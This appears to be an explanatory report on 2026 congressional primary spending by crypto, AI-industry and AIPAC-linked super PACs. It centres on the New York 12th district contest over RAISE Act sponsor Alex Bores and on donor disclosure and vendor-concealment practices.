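In races where the groups backed the same candidate, they may have planned their spending together, which the law permits as long as they don't involve the candidates. They may have the same donors and staff, or each may have chosen the candidate for its own reasons. Shared donors and staff best explain why Fairshake and Leading the Future agreed, and separate choices best explain why AIPAC sometimes joined them.

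The crypto and AI networks are closely tied. By Duong's count, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $74 million to the main crypto and AI PACs, with about $50 million going to Leading the Future and about $24 million to Fairshake. The firm has also invested in OpenAI, and in Coinbase, Ripple and Uniswap, three crypto companies that together gave Fairshake more than $81 million.

Vlasto, who works for both networks, is also treasurer of Think Big and signed its first report on Bean and Jackson. White adds that OpenAI's Chris Lehane sits on Coinbase's board and helped establish Fairshake. She describes him as one of the people behind Leading the Future, although OpenAI says it does not direct the network.

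These ties show most clearly in Republican races. By November 2, the Republican arms of Fairshake and Leading the Future had both spent money in 15 contests and supported the same candidate in each, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*. Groups choosing independently would probably have disagreed at least once. No progressives were running in those primaries, so hostility to the left cannot explain the agreement, and it isn't needed to explain the shared support for Bean and Torres either.

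White concludes that the crypto and AI groups are mostly "coordinating" because, with the same people running both, "it seems unlikely this is coincidence". She is probably right that it is not a coincidence, but people who work for both networks could judge candidates the same way for each without planning jointly, and the spending reports don't show which happened.

The groups can also follow each other's spending through public sources, without private talks. Capitol Fax's *Totally uncoordinated, I'm sure* (2026) quoted a Fox News report in mid-February on Leading the Future's plan to spend seven figures each on Jackson and Bean. FEC filings then show each purchase within days.

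Joint purchasing would be better evidence of a plan. In its February filing, Think Big reported paying Lantern Production Consultants, a Nevada company, while Protect Progress paid a different company, in Maryland, for its Menefee ads. But these company names are weak evidence of who did the work. Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC in May alleging that Think Big and American Mission were unlawfully concealing who received their money. If that is true, the two networks could be using the same consultants without disclosing it in their public reports. The FEC had too few members to rule on the complaint.

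The many primaries in which only one interest spent money could be a sign of coordination, since well-organized allies might divide the races among themselves. Illinois's 2nd district is evidence against that explanation, at least for AIPAC, because the groups spent $4.4 million and $1.4 million on opposing candidates there.

The AIPAC-tied committees acted together, since UDP funded them. But neither Duong nor White documents an overlap of donors and staff between these committees and the tech groups like the one between Fairshake and Leading the Future. Bean and Boafo both had records that would appeal to each group separately. Where no candidate suited every group, as in the 2nd district, the groups did not all back the same one.

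Public First's known donors are a separate group. The clearest link between crypto money and the pro-regulation side is Chris Larsen, and his spending counts against the idea that the groups back the same candidates. Ripple, which Larsen cofounded, gave Fairshake $25 million in the second half of 2025. Larsen then put millions of his own money into supporting Bores, the one Democrat whom Fairshake's sister network in AI was trying to defeat.

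## The contest over Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old member of the New York State Assembly, entered the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to WYSU. Its representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring after more than three decades, and the seat is so safely Democratic that the winner of the June 23, 2026, primary would almost certainly go to Congress. Bores had worked in the tech industry for nearly a decade, partly at the data company Palantir, before he won his Assembly seat in 2022. He was the lead Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, and that bill made the race the most expensive one that either AI network entered.

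### What the RAISE Act requires

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is mainly a disclosure law for the biggest AI developers. Its final text applies most of its duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all large enough.

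Each company must publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks and summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

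A company that learns of a critical safety incident must tell a state office within 72 hours. If someone's life is in imminent danger, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. A company also violates the law if it fails to follow its own published safety plan. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

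Bores and his partner in the state Senate, Andrew Gounardes, had wanted the RAISE Act to carry fines of $10 million and $30 million (The New Republic, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). A $3 million fine is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). She signed the amended, final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

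### Why Leading the Future chose him

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, a month before Hochul signed the bill. He had learned of it by phone the day before. Bores (2026) writes in *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, that three weeks later the network put its planned spending against him at $10 million or more.

The network's leaders said Bores had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation", Newsio reported. Bores believed they wanted to frighten other lawmakers, and wrote that the founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for his campaign, told The New Republic that the message to members of Congress was that they would face "complete political destruction" if they tried to regulate the industry.

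The choice of target supports Bores's account. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and his main rival for the nomination, had cosponsored the RAISE Act, yet the network spent nothing against him. If the network had mainly wanted a representative who opposed state AI laws, this district was a poor place to look for one. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, similarly told the Associated Press that the district was an odd choice for donors friendly to Trump because it is so liberal. Attacking the bill's best-known author makes more sense as a warning to anyone thinking of writing a similar bill. The warning may also have been meant for Hochul, who was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act.

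### Following the money

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, paid for the attacks. It had spent $7.6 million by June 17 (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*) and $8.2 million by the end. On election night, Bores said his opponents had spent over $10 million, which matches the network's pledge but exceeds its reported spending.

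Estimates of spending on Bores's side vary much more. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent at least $13.2 million. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico tally of about $18 million, and Leading the Future told The New Republic that Anthropic and its allies had spent $21 million through five super PACs.

| Source | Spent for Bores | What it appears to count |
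|---|---|---|
| FEC reports | $13.2 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC alone |
| WYSU | About $15 million | Groups linked to Anthropic (its $23 million for both companies' groups, less Think Big's $8.2 million) |
| City & State | About $18 million | Groups linked to Anthropic, plus Chris Larsen's super PAC |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | AI super PACs that favor stronger safety rules |
| Leading the Future, in The New Republic | $21 million | Five super PACs that it ties to Anthropic and its allies |

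These figures are mostly compatible. Larsen, the crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, spent $3.3 million through You Can Push Back. Adding that to WYSU's $15 million gives City & State's $18 million. WYSU also puts spending by all AI and tech groups, on both sides, at more than $29 million. That leaves about $21 million for Bores, so Leading the Future's total may well be right. Leading the Future was less accurate in calling the five groups "dark-money super PACs," since Larsen was on record as his group's donor before the vote.

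On any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Think Big, by somewhere between 1.6 and 2.6 to one.

Leading the Future also said that Anthropic's side had started the spending war, but the network named its target in November and promised $10 million in December, before Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First's nonprofit in February. Larsen said that his involvement "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, made a better version of the network's complaint when he told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't promoted state AI laws. But that was lobbying over legislation, which other companies in the industry were doing too. In New York alone, one industry campaign group spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation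 in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher, who had once worked for him. A contribution that large could legally go only to an outside group. Together with the $29 million from AI and tech groups, it brought outside money in the race to about $39 million.

### The ads and the argument over who owned Bores

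In an early ad, the Leading the Future network warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". This was the network's real objection, but it was hard to persuade voters of it in New York, where 84% of respondents in a June 2025 poll had supported the bill.

The network also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps the government enforce immigration law. Bores says he quit during Trump's first term because of that work. Democratic voters in Manhattan were probably much more likely to object to a candidate's work at Palantir than to his support for an AI safety law. In *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, a supporter complained that the attack ads left out AI safety because the network's position on it was so unpopular. The early ad didn't leave it out, but the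 supporter's explanation is plausible for the Palantir ads.

The same post says that Palantir sponsored the super PAC, but the known connection is looser. Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale gave to the network's Republican arm through another of his companies, so his money probably didn't pay for any of Think Big's ads against Bores. Even so, a Palantir cofounder was helping to fund the network's campaigns while it condemned Bores for having worked at Palantir.

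Bores's allies focused their messaging on the attacks against him. The day Leading the Future named him as a target, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said in a press release that the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety. The American Prospect reported that Guardrails Alliance, which received money from several progressive groups, spent $250,000 on two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted to stop Bores. A week before the vote, Bores called the spending against him "in its way, a credential".

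That argument became harder to make as money arrived on Bores's side. At a debate in early June, Lasher said that Bores was telling voters "half the story", leaving out Anthropic and "a crypto billionaire", according to Fortune (2026). Jack Schlossberg, another candidate and a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future likewise said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds had spent millions to send Bores to Congress, as his network had predicted.

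Bores replied that the contest was between two ideologies, not two companies. Brad Carson of Public First made a similar argument and added that his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. Anthropic's own donations could not pay for election ads, but its employees' donations almost certainly did. Lasher's charge was therefore imprecise about the source of the money, but he was right that people with a large stake in one AI company were helping to fund Bores's defense.

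### The result

Eight Democrats were on the ballot. Lasher won the primary with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, a gap of a few thousand votes. Schlossberg came third with 11%, followed by Nina Schwalbe with 7% and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking Trump, with 6%. Lasher won the general election in November.

Lasher led one mid-May survey, and Rogelberg writes that observers expected him to beat Bores. Bores had gained support, though. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved.

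In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment. He promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, whom he had just beaten. He also supports a moratorium on building data centers, a policy neither network wants.

### A warning to the authors of AI laws

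Bores had predicted that if the network beat him, "a chilling effect will sweep into every statehouse" and every congressional office. An opinion piece on Common Dreams later cited his defeat as a sign that the industry's approach "may be working". Other politicians could draw that lesson even if the ads had little to do with the result. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly addressing politicians all along, and that Leading the Future was telling them that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input would become a target.

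In New York, at least, the warning has had little visible effect. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a much stricter bill that Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices, and a state office could limit the computing power that developers use for training. Gounardes had written the first law with Bores and had seen what followed, so the attack should have been more likely to deter him than anyone else.

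The first law has also kept its support. Hochul had weakened the bill and endorsed Lasher, but in September she appeared with Bores at a press conference on putting the law into effect. In November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce it, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race on the same day as the New York primary, after months of criticizing AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill.

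This doesn't rule out a chilling effect elsewhere, because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too nervous to write. Members of Congress may also be more cautious than state legislators, because the two networks' federal super PACs can spend directly on congressional races.

### A defeat for Public First

Public First put about half of its election money into this race and lost. Kovacevich says the group wanted to boast of having elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". But six days before the vote, Carson told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

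Because Carson said this beforehand, it was more than an excuse for losing. But it raises the question of why his network spent $13.2 million on a race between two supporters of the same law. On policy alone, the money would have done more in a race where the candidates disagreed about AI. Public First's better answer is its promise that no official who backs AI safeguards will stand alone. Bores had that support and came close to winning, but a win would have been much more reassuring to a legislator deciding whether to write an AI bill.

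### A costly success for Leading the Future

Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the seat went to another sponsor of the law the network had attacked him for. When Axios asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Calvin took the network's lack of celebration as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible for the loss.

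He went further and credited "the backlash from their push" with lifting Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of winning. That is hard to establish, because Bores had been in the race for only about a month when the network named him, and little-known candidates in crowded fields often poll in single digits at that stage. His rise also coincided with millions of dollars in friendly advertising. The attacks clearly brought in donors, including Larsen, and news coverage that few state legislators ever get, but the result doesn't show whether they also made voters like Bores more.

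The race also did not turn AI into an issue that decides many votes. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue among more than 6,000 respondents, but it still ranked 29th of 39 issues.

### A local race

Factors other than AI can explain most of the result. Nadler had endorsed Lasher on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. Hochul, another of Lasher's former bosses, had also endorsed him. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) describes him as a longtime member of the party establishment who ran as the most experienced candidate. City & State's account lists the West Side first among the night's winners because Lasher kept the seat in that half of the district, while Bores represents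 the East Side in the Assembly. Bloomberg's $10 million also exceeded Think Big's spending.

This is the most convincing of the four explanations. Lasher had the advantages that usually win an open seat, he led in May, and he and Bores had backed the same AI law, so voters who cared about AI safety had no strong reason to prefer one of them. But the AI money could still have mattered. Bores would have won if just over 2% of voters had switched to him from Lasher, and $8 million spent on ads about Palantir and other subjects might have changed that many votes. The money spent supporting Bores might equally have kept him from losing by more.

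### Two AI interests

The race is the strongest evidence against treating AI money as a single force in Democratic primaries, since so much of it went to opposite sides. Progressive groups, through Guardrails Alliance, ended up on the same side as Anthropic's employees and investors. Even Bores wrote of "the same industry that lost in Albany" coming after him, while another part of that industry was paying for millions of dollars in ads supporting him.

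The contest was also unusual. Kovacevich said in June that no other election had drawn in both sides of the AI industry, and that a repeat was hard to foresee. In most Democratic primaries, at most one of the networks spent money, so a candidate there could not have counted on money from a rival network.

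## Whether voters can tell who pays for the ads

In New York's 12th district, the candidates argued publicly about which AI company was behind which ads. Voters in most other primaries had little information beyond the ads, and the AI groups' ads rarely mentioned AI. Leading the Future's super PACs had disclosed their main donors before anyone voted, but most of Public First's election money came from donors the public may never be able to identify. In Illinois, the AIPAC-tied committees ran ads that weren't about Israel and named their donors only after the primary.

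### What the ads were about

NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* reported in late February that the two AI networks' ads in the first primaries had not mentioned AI and were about immigration raids, health care and Trump. In June, a news story on ArcaMax reported that both networks had still largely avoided mentioning AI in their ads. The main exceptions were in New York, where an early ad attacked Alex Bores over his AI law and Chris Larsen's super PAC paid for ads on AI safety.

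Each network also gave Democratic and Republican voters opposite messages. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an article for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, said Ben McAdams of Utah "fought back against MAGA". The network's Republican arm, American Mission, called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms also ran ads that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

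A Democrat who saw the McAdams ad might have cared less about AI policy than about who paid for the attack on MAGA. Moore points out that Greg and Anna Brockman, two of the network's main donors, also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC. This is a more serious complaint than the absence of AI from the ads, because the network asked Democrats to trust a candidate for opposing Trump while taking some of its money from two of Trump's largest donors.

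The separate party arms make it harder for voters to tell who pays for the ads. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept that voters are less likely to trust a message from a group that also supports the other party. Nida Allam, who lost to Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, thinks Public First split its operation to avoid the criticism that AIPAC's super PAC gets for taking money from Trump supporters. Some donors also want the split. The investor Ron Conway gave to the crypto network's Democratic arm in 2024 and broke with the network later that year because it had backed a Republican for the Senate in Ohio.

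Brown reported that in Illinois, television ads and fliers from the AI and crypto groups "only occasionally alluded to their industries" and mostly carried promises to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee complained to Brown that corporations were painting their candidates "as fearless progressives". Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, said voters got no clear signal about which candidates were progressive or moderate on AI and crypto.

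How much this harms voters depends on the race. In North Carolina's 4th district, Foushee and Allam disagreed over data centers, but Public First's ad presented Foushee as a progressive fighter on immigration raids and on holding Trump accountable. Andrabi objects that the pro-Foushee ads never mentioned the disagreement. Voters could still hear about it from Allam, who attacked Foushee over the AI money, and from a small digital ad by Justice Democrats, though Public First was spending far more on its ad.

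The narrator of a February ad for Bores said that "right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat". Jobs and Democracy PAC, which paid for the ad, got most of its money from a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

### The defense of the ads

Brad Carson of Public First told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". He said people worry about the cost of living, corruption and whether the economy works for them, and that these concerns are "inseparable from AI". NBC News noted that groups concerned with Israel, crypto and the environment have also long campaigned on whatever matters most to the voters in a race.

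People who look up the groups can learn their aims. Think Big's website said that it backed Democrats with "a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and opposed those without one, according to an FEC complaint by the Campaign Legal Center. But a viewer would have to notice the committee's name in the disclaimer and search for it, and the names give little sign of a link to AI. The Texas Tribune found that AI-linked groups with "generic-sounding names" had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas.

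Leading the Future and Public First both ran ads that avoided AI, probably because few people vote on the issue. Progressives tend to assume the reason is that the donors' agenda is unpopular. This may well be true of Leading the Future, since few voters want weaker AI laws, but it doesn't explain Public First's ads, because most Americans agree with its call for more regulation.

That is a convincing defense of the ads as a way to win elections, but it doesn't answer the complaint that voters can't judge what a group wants from the candidate it is helping. A group that wins a seat with ads about Trump may later treat the result as support for its position on AI, although voters were never asked about AI.

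### How the Illinois committees kept their donors secret

By February 2026, two new super PACs, Elect Chicago Women and Affordable Chicago Now, were spending millions of dollars on ads in three Illinois House primaries. Jewish Insider reported that the ads did not focus on Israel. A third group, Chicago Progressive Partnership, joined later.

The public could follow the spending almost as it happened. Elect Chicago Women spent $500,000 on February 28 and reported it to the FEC at 8:54 the next morning, naming the company in Gulf Breeze, Florida, that it had paid. On March 6, Affordable Chicago Now reported to the FEC a direct mail purchase it had made the day before. Neither group had to disclose in these reports where its money came from.

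Illinois voted on March 17, and committees that filed monthly had until March 20 to submit their reports covering February. All three groups disclosed their donors after the primary, by which time they had spent more than $16.1 million.

The late reports showed that AIPAC's super PAC, the United Democracy Project (UDP), had funded the first two groups. Elect Chicago Women had given $1 million to the third, Chicago Progressive Partnership, so even a voter who had seen its donor list early would have found another unfamiliar committee on it. The Intercept reported that two wealthy Chicago investors, Michael Sacks and Anthony Davis, had also contributed.

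Some voters probably guessed that AIPAC was paying for the ads. Journalists had noticed that the groups used the same vendors as AIPAC's known committees, and HuffPost wrote that people widely suspected a link. But a rival who wanted to make that claim to voters had only circumstantial evidence. In the Senate primary on the same day, by contrast, Fairshake's crypto donors were on record, and Juliana Stratton attacked the "MAGA-backed crypto bros" behind the ads against her.

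Lead Left, a Republican-funded super PAC, did not report where its money came from until after the Democratic contests in which it advertised. It registered on April 24 and in May began running ads for far-left candidates in Pennsylvania and Texas. Pennsylvania voted on May 19 and Texas held its runoff on May 26, according to NOTUS. On June 20, Lead Left reported that all its money had come from Conservative Americans PAC, a Republican-aligned group. Lead Left had spent more than $3.1 million to help Democrats whom Republicans thought they could beat in November.

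This case comes from Campaign Legal Center's *"Pop-up" Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark*, published on December 2, 2026. The center counted 65 pop-up super PACs in the 2026 cycle, which spent about $80 million before naming their backers. This use of the deadlines is legal. The three Illinois groups' spending equaled about a fifth of the $80 million.

### Which AI groups disclosed in time

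The two AI networks didn't use pop-ups. They set up their committees months before the primaries, so regular reports came due before people voted.

| Committee | Main source of money | On record before the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big and American Mission | Leading the Future, which four people fund almost entirely | Yes, by the end of January |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | Yes, by June 10 for New York's June 23 primary |
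| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action, a nonprofit | The nonprofit's name, but not its donors |
| Three Illinois committees | UDP and wealthy individuals | No |
| Lead Left | Conservative Americans PAC | No |

Think Big registered on October 15, 2025, and filed its first donor report on January 30, 2026, more than six weeks before the Illinois primary. The report listed Ron Conway and Leading the Future as donors, and Leading the Future's own public filings listed Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans. Few voters would check both, but reporters and opposing campaigns did. Large gifts in later months came mostly from the same people, so the delay in reporting them concealed little.

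Public First's money can usually be traced in its filings only as far as Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, even after the election. In that respect it is worse than a pop-up super PAC, which has to name its donors eventually. The gifts that Anthropic employees made directly to one of Public First's super PACs did become public, but only after New York had voted.

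Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First Action, told The Intercept that the group did not intend to name its other donors. He said that all the groups made the disclosures the law requires and that their ads carried the required disclaimers. He also said he would welcome a broader conversation about transparency, "starting with the hundreds of millions Big Tech companies are spending" against AI regulation.

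His claim about the law is probably right, but it doesn't help voters who want to know who paid. Starting that conversation with the other side's money is also odd, since Leading the Future's super PACs are more open than Public First's. A fairer point in Public First's favor is that both parties do the same. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* found that the four main party super PACs took $197.7 million from allied dark-money groups between January 2025 and June 2026.

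Leading the Future has a nonprofit of its own, Build American AI, which need not name its donors either. On April 1, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that the country needed to invest in "American-made AI". She labeled the video an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. Lorenz reported in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* (2026) that Build American AI had. WIRED (2026) printed sample text that the group offered to creators, which warned that China could get "personal data from me and my kids". These posts promoted a view of AI rather than a candidate, so the rules on reporting election ads would not normally cover them. They were harder for viewers to trace than Think Big's ads, which at least named a committee.

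### The payments through Delaware companies

Leading the Future's arms have been much less open about whom they pay. By late October, Think Big had reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group. Bot Mutiny, summarizing The Intercept's analysis, describes both recipients as newly created Delaware companies. The payments total $38.7 million, most of what the network spent in 2026.

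The public can't see who made the ads, ran the polls and sent the text messages, because the super PACs pay for that work through these companies. The companies don't hide the super PACs' donors, who are already on file.

In its May complaint, the Campaign Legal Center gave evidence that neither company is an ordinary contractor. Both were registered on October 30, 2025, and list Nevada mail centers as their addresses. The center found no website for either, no client of Lantern's except Think Big, and no client of Summit Ridge's except American Mission and a Florida committee funded by Leading the Future. Yet Think Big reported paying Lantern, then only weeks old, for research, polling, television and digital ads, direct mail, several kinds of consulting and even payment-processing fees. Few firms, even established ones, offer all of these services.

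Federal law requires a committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but in 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it didn't have to list its media firm's subcontractors. The commission's main reasons were that the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated with it at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. The center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions, so the super PACs should have listed the firms that did the work.

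The FEC has penalized committees for similar arrangements. In 2002 it reached a settlement with Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign, which had paid a phone-bank company through its media firm. Jenkins admitted that he wanted to hide the company's name because it had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Nobody at Leading the Future has made a similar admission, and the evidence in its case is circumstantial.

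A more recent case favors the network. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint about another political committee's payments, partly because they thought a committee must look past its vendor only when the vendor is "merely a conduit" for someone else. The center calls that view legally flawed. If the commissioners' view prevails, the network's case depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge do any real work themselves, and public records don't show whether they have employees. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. An investigation could establish the facts, but the FEC did not have enough members to open one.

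Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* also suggests innocent-sounding motives. Consultants may not want the public to connect them with opposition to AI rules. They may also worry about working for a network that supports both parties, since politicians press consultants to serve only one.

Even so, the missing names make other rules harder to enforce. For example, outsiders can't check for coordination through a shared consultant if they don't know who the consultants are. Vendor names also gave journalists their first evidence that AIPAC was behind the Illinois committees. In Michigan, a vendor's name raised the same suspicion about the Center for Democratic Priorities, which had bought its ads for Haley Stevens through a consulting firm that an AIPAC-affiliated super PAC also used. AIPAC denied funding those ads. If pop-up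 groups began using new Delaware companies too, as Lead Left seems to have done, voters would lose even that clue.

### Whether knowing the donors changes minds

*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by the political scientists Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, reports an experiment on the effect of disclosure. Participants saw an attack ad that seemed to come from either a candidate or an unfamiliar group, and some were also told about the group's donors. The ad worked better when it seemed to come from the group, but information about the donors removed that advantage.

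This suggests that a committee with a name like Elect Chicago Women benefits from keeping its donors secret until after the vote. A candidate who attacks a rival risks looking self-interested, while an unknown group has no reputation to lose. The result applies most directly to attack ads, such as those Elect Chicago Women ran against Daniel Biss and Chicago Progressive Partnership ran against Junaid Ahmed. It is less relevant to the positive ads that made up most of Think Big's spending on Democrats outside New York.

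The experiment also showed people the information, which an FEC filing doesn't do. Think Big's donors were on record by January, but its ads named only Think Big, so most viewers probably knew about as much about its funding as people who saw an unknown group's ad. Early disclosure helps mainly by giving rival candidates and reporters time to spread the information. They are more likely to do so in a prominent race like New York's 12th than in a crowded primary that gets little coverage.

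Public hostility to AI money could make the effect larger. In a Data for Progress poll of over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, commissioned the poll. Respondents may also give this fact much less weight in a real election, where they know the candidates' parties, records and endorsements.

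## Whether the money decided the primaries

Secrecy about donors matters most if the ads they pay for change who wins. The groups' win rates, which they cite as proof that their ads do change results, are high mainly because the groups usually back candidates who would probably have won anyway. But research on advertising suggests that the sums spent in 2026 could have changed the result of a close primary. The clearest example involving AI money is Valerie Foushee's narrow win in North Carolina.

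### What a win rate measures

After the November election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the crypto network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, splits almost the same races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. These counts cover primaries and general elections in both parties.

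Fairshake won 84 of the 92 races. A group with no influence on voters could expect to win about 83, or 90%, by backing the favorite in those 74 races and choosing at random between two candidates in the other 18.

As in 2024, the network's choice of races made a high win rate likely. In October it announced 32 House candidates for the general election. All were incumbents and all but four held safe seats, while several reliable allies in tough races got nothing, according to White (2026), in *Issue 111*. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* describes the same habit in primaries, where both Fairshake and Leading the Future typically spend in the contest of the party likely to win the seat, often on candidates already likely to win it.

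Competitive primaries are a better test. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in them, again across both parties, and $30.8 million (nearly two-thirds) went to the winning side. The three major losses that White lists were all in Democratic primaries: the attacks on Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford in Illinois, and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida's 24th district. Those three account for $14.9 million of the $17.7 million spent on the losing side, so the industry's losses in competitive primaries were mostly in Democratic ones.

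White's election-night tally, which also includes the AI groups, covers the primaries for 88 seats in both parties. The crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in 80 (91%), failed in four and had mixed results in four. But White reports that $37.6 million of the $133.8 million they spent in those primaries, or 28%, was on the losing side. Public First's support for Alex Bores in New York and the spending against Stratton would together make up more than three-fifths of the losing money.

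Counting dollars corrects for the many small, safe bets, but one very expensive race can dominate the total. Neither measure shows what would have happened without the money. Some tallies can even count a race as a success when the group got the opposite of what it wanted. AIPAC's super PAC attacked Tom Malinowski in New Jersey, and he lost, but to a much harsher critic of Israel.

### The AI networks' record

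Before the June primaries, Axios wrote that crypto and AI groups had "largely succeeded in elevating their preferred candidates". By early July, only one of Leading the Future's candidates had lost a primary, and CNBC reported that an overwhelming number of Public First's candidates had also won.

Most of those wins are weak evidence that the money decided the race. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI super PACs support the incumbent in most cases, and incumbents overwhelmingly win.

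Races for open seats are more informative. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million through Think Big in each of three Democratic primaries with no incumbent running. It supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and it opposed Bores, who lost. The two races that went its way received 87% of the money, but nearly all of that was the $8.2 million spent against Bores, whom observers expected to lose. In the two Illinois races, Think Big spent more on the loser than on the winner.

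Public First's record depends even more on how one counts. It spent more than $1 million in each of two Democratic primaries. It spent $1.6 million supporting Foushee, who won, and at least $13.2 million supporting Bores, who lost, so only about 11% of its money in those two races supported the winner.

| Network | Democratic primaries | Aim achieved | Share of money on the successful side |
|---|---|---|---|
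| Leading the Future | Illinois 2nd and 8th, New York 12th | 2 of 3 | 87% |
| Leading the Future, without New York | Illinois 2nd and 8th | 1 of 2 | 44% |
| Public First | North Carolina 4th, New York 12th | 1 of 2 | 11% |

These races are far too few to show whether either network can win contests its candidates would otherwise lose. More races wouldn't solve the problem, because the groups don't choose them at random. Money looks more powerful than it is when groups back likely winners, and less powerful when they spend heavily to rescue a weak candidate or stop a strong one. Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats had the second pattern in mind when he told Axios that groups with popular candidates or policies wouldn't need to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. If he is right, the groups will often spend the most on races that are already going badly for them, and they will lose some of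 those races even if every ad wins votes.

### What researchers have measured

Experiments avoid this problem by randomizing who sees a campaign's message. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. Campaigns had used mail, phone calls, visits or ads to reach some voters but not others, and researchers compared how the two groups voted or said they would vote. In general elections, the average effect close to election day was zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact persuaded about one voter in 800.

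They expected ads to matter more in primaries. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and ads rarely change that. Candidates in a Democratic primary share a party label, so information from a flyer or an ad is more useful to voters who know little else about them.

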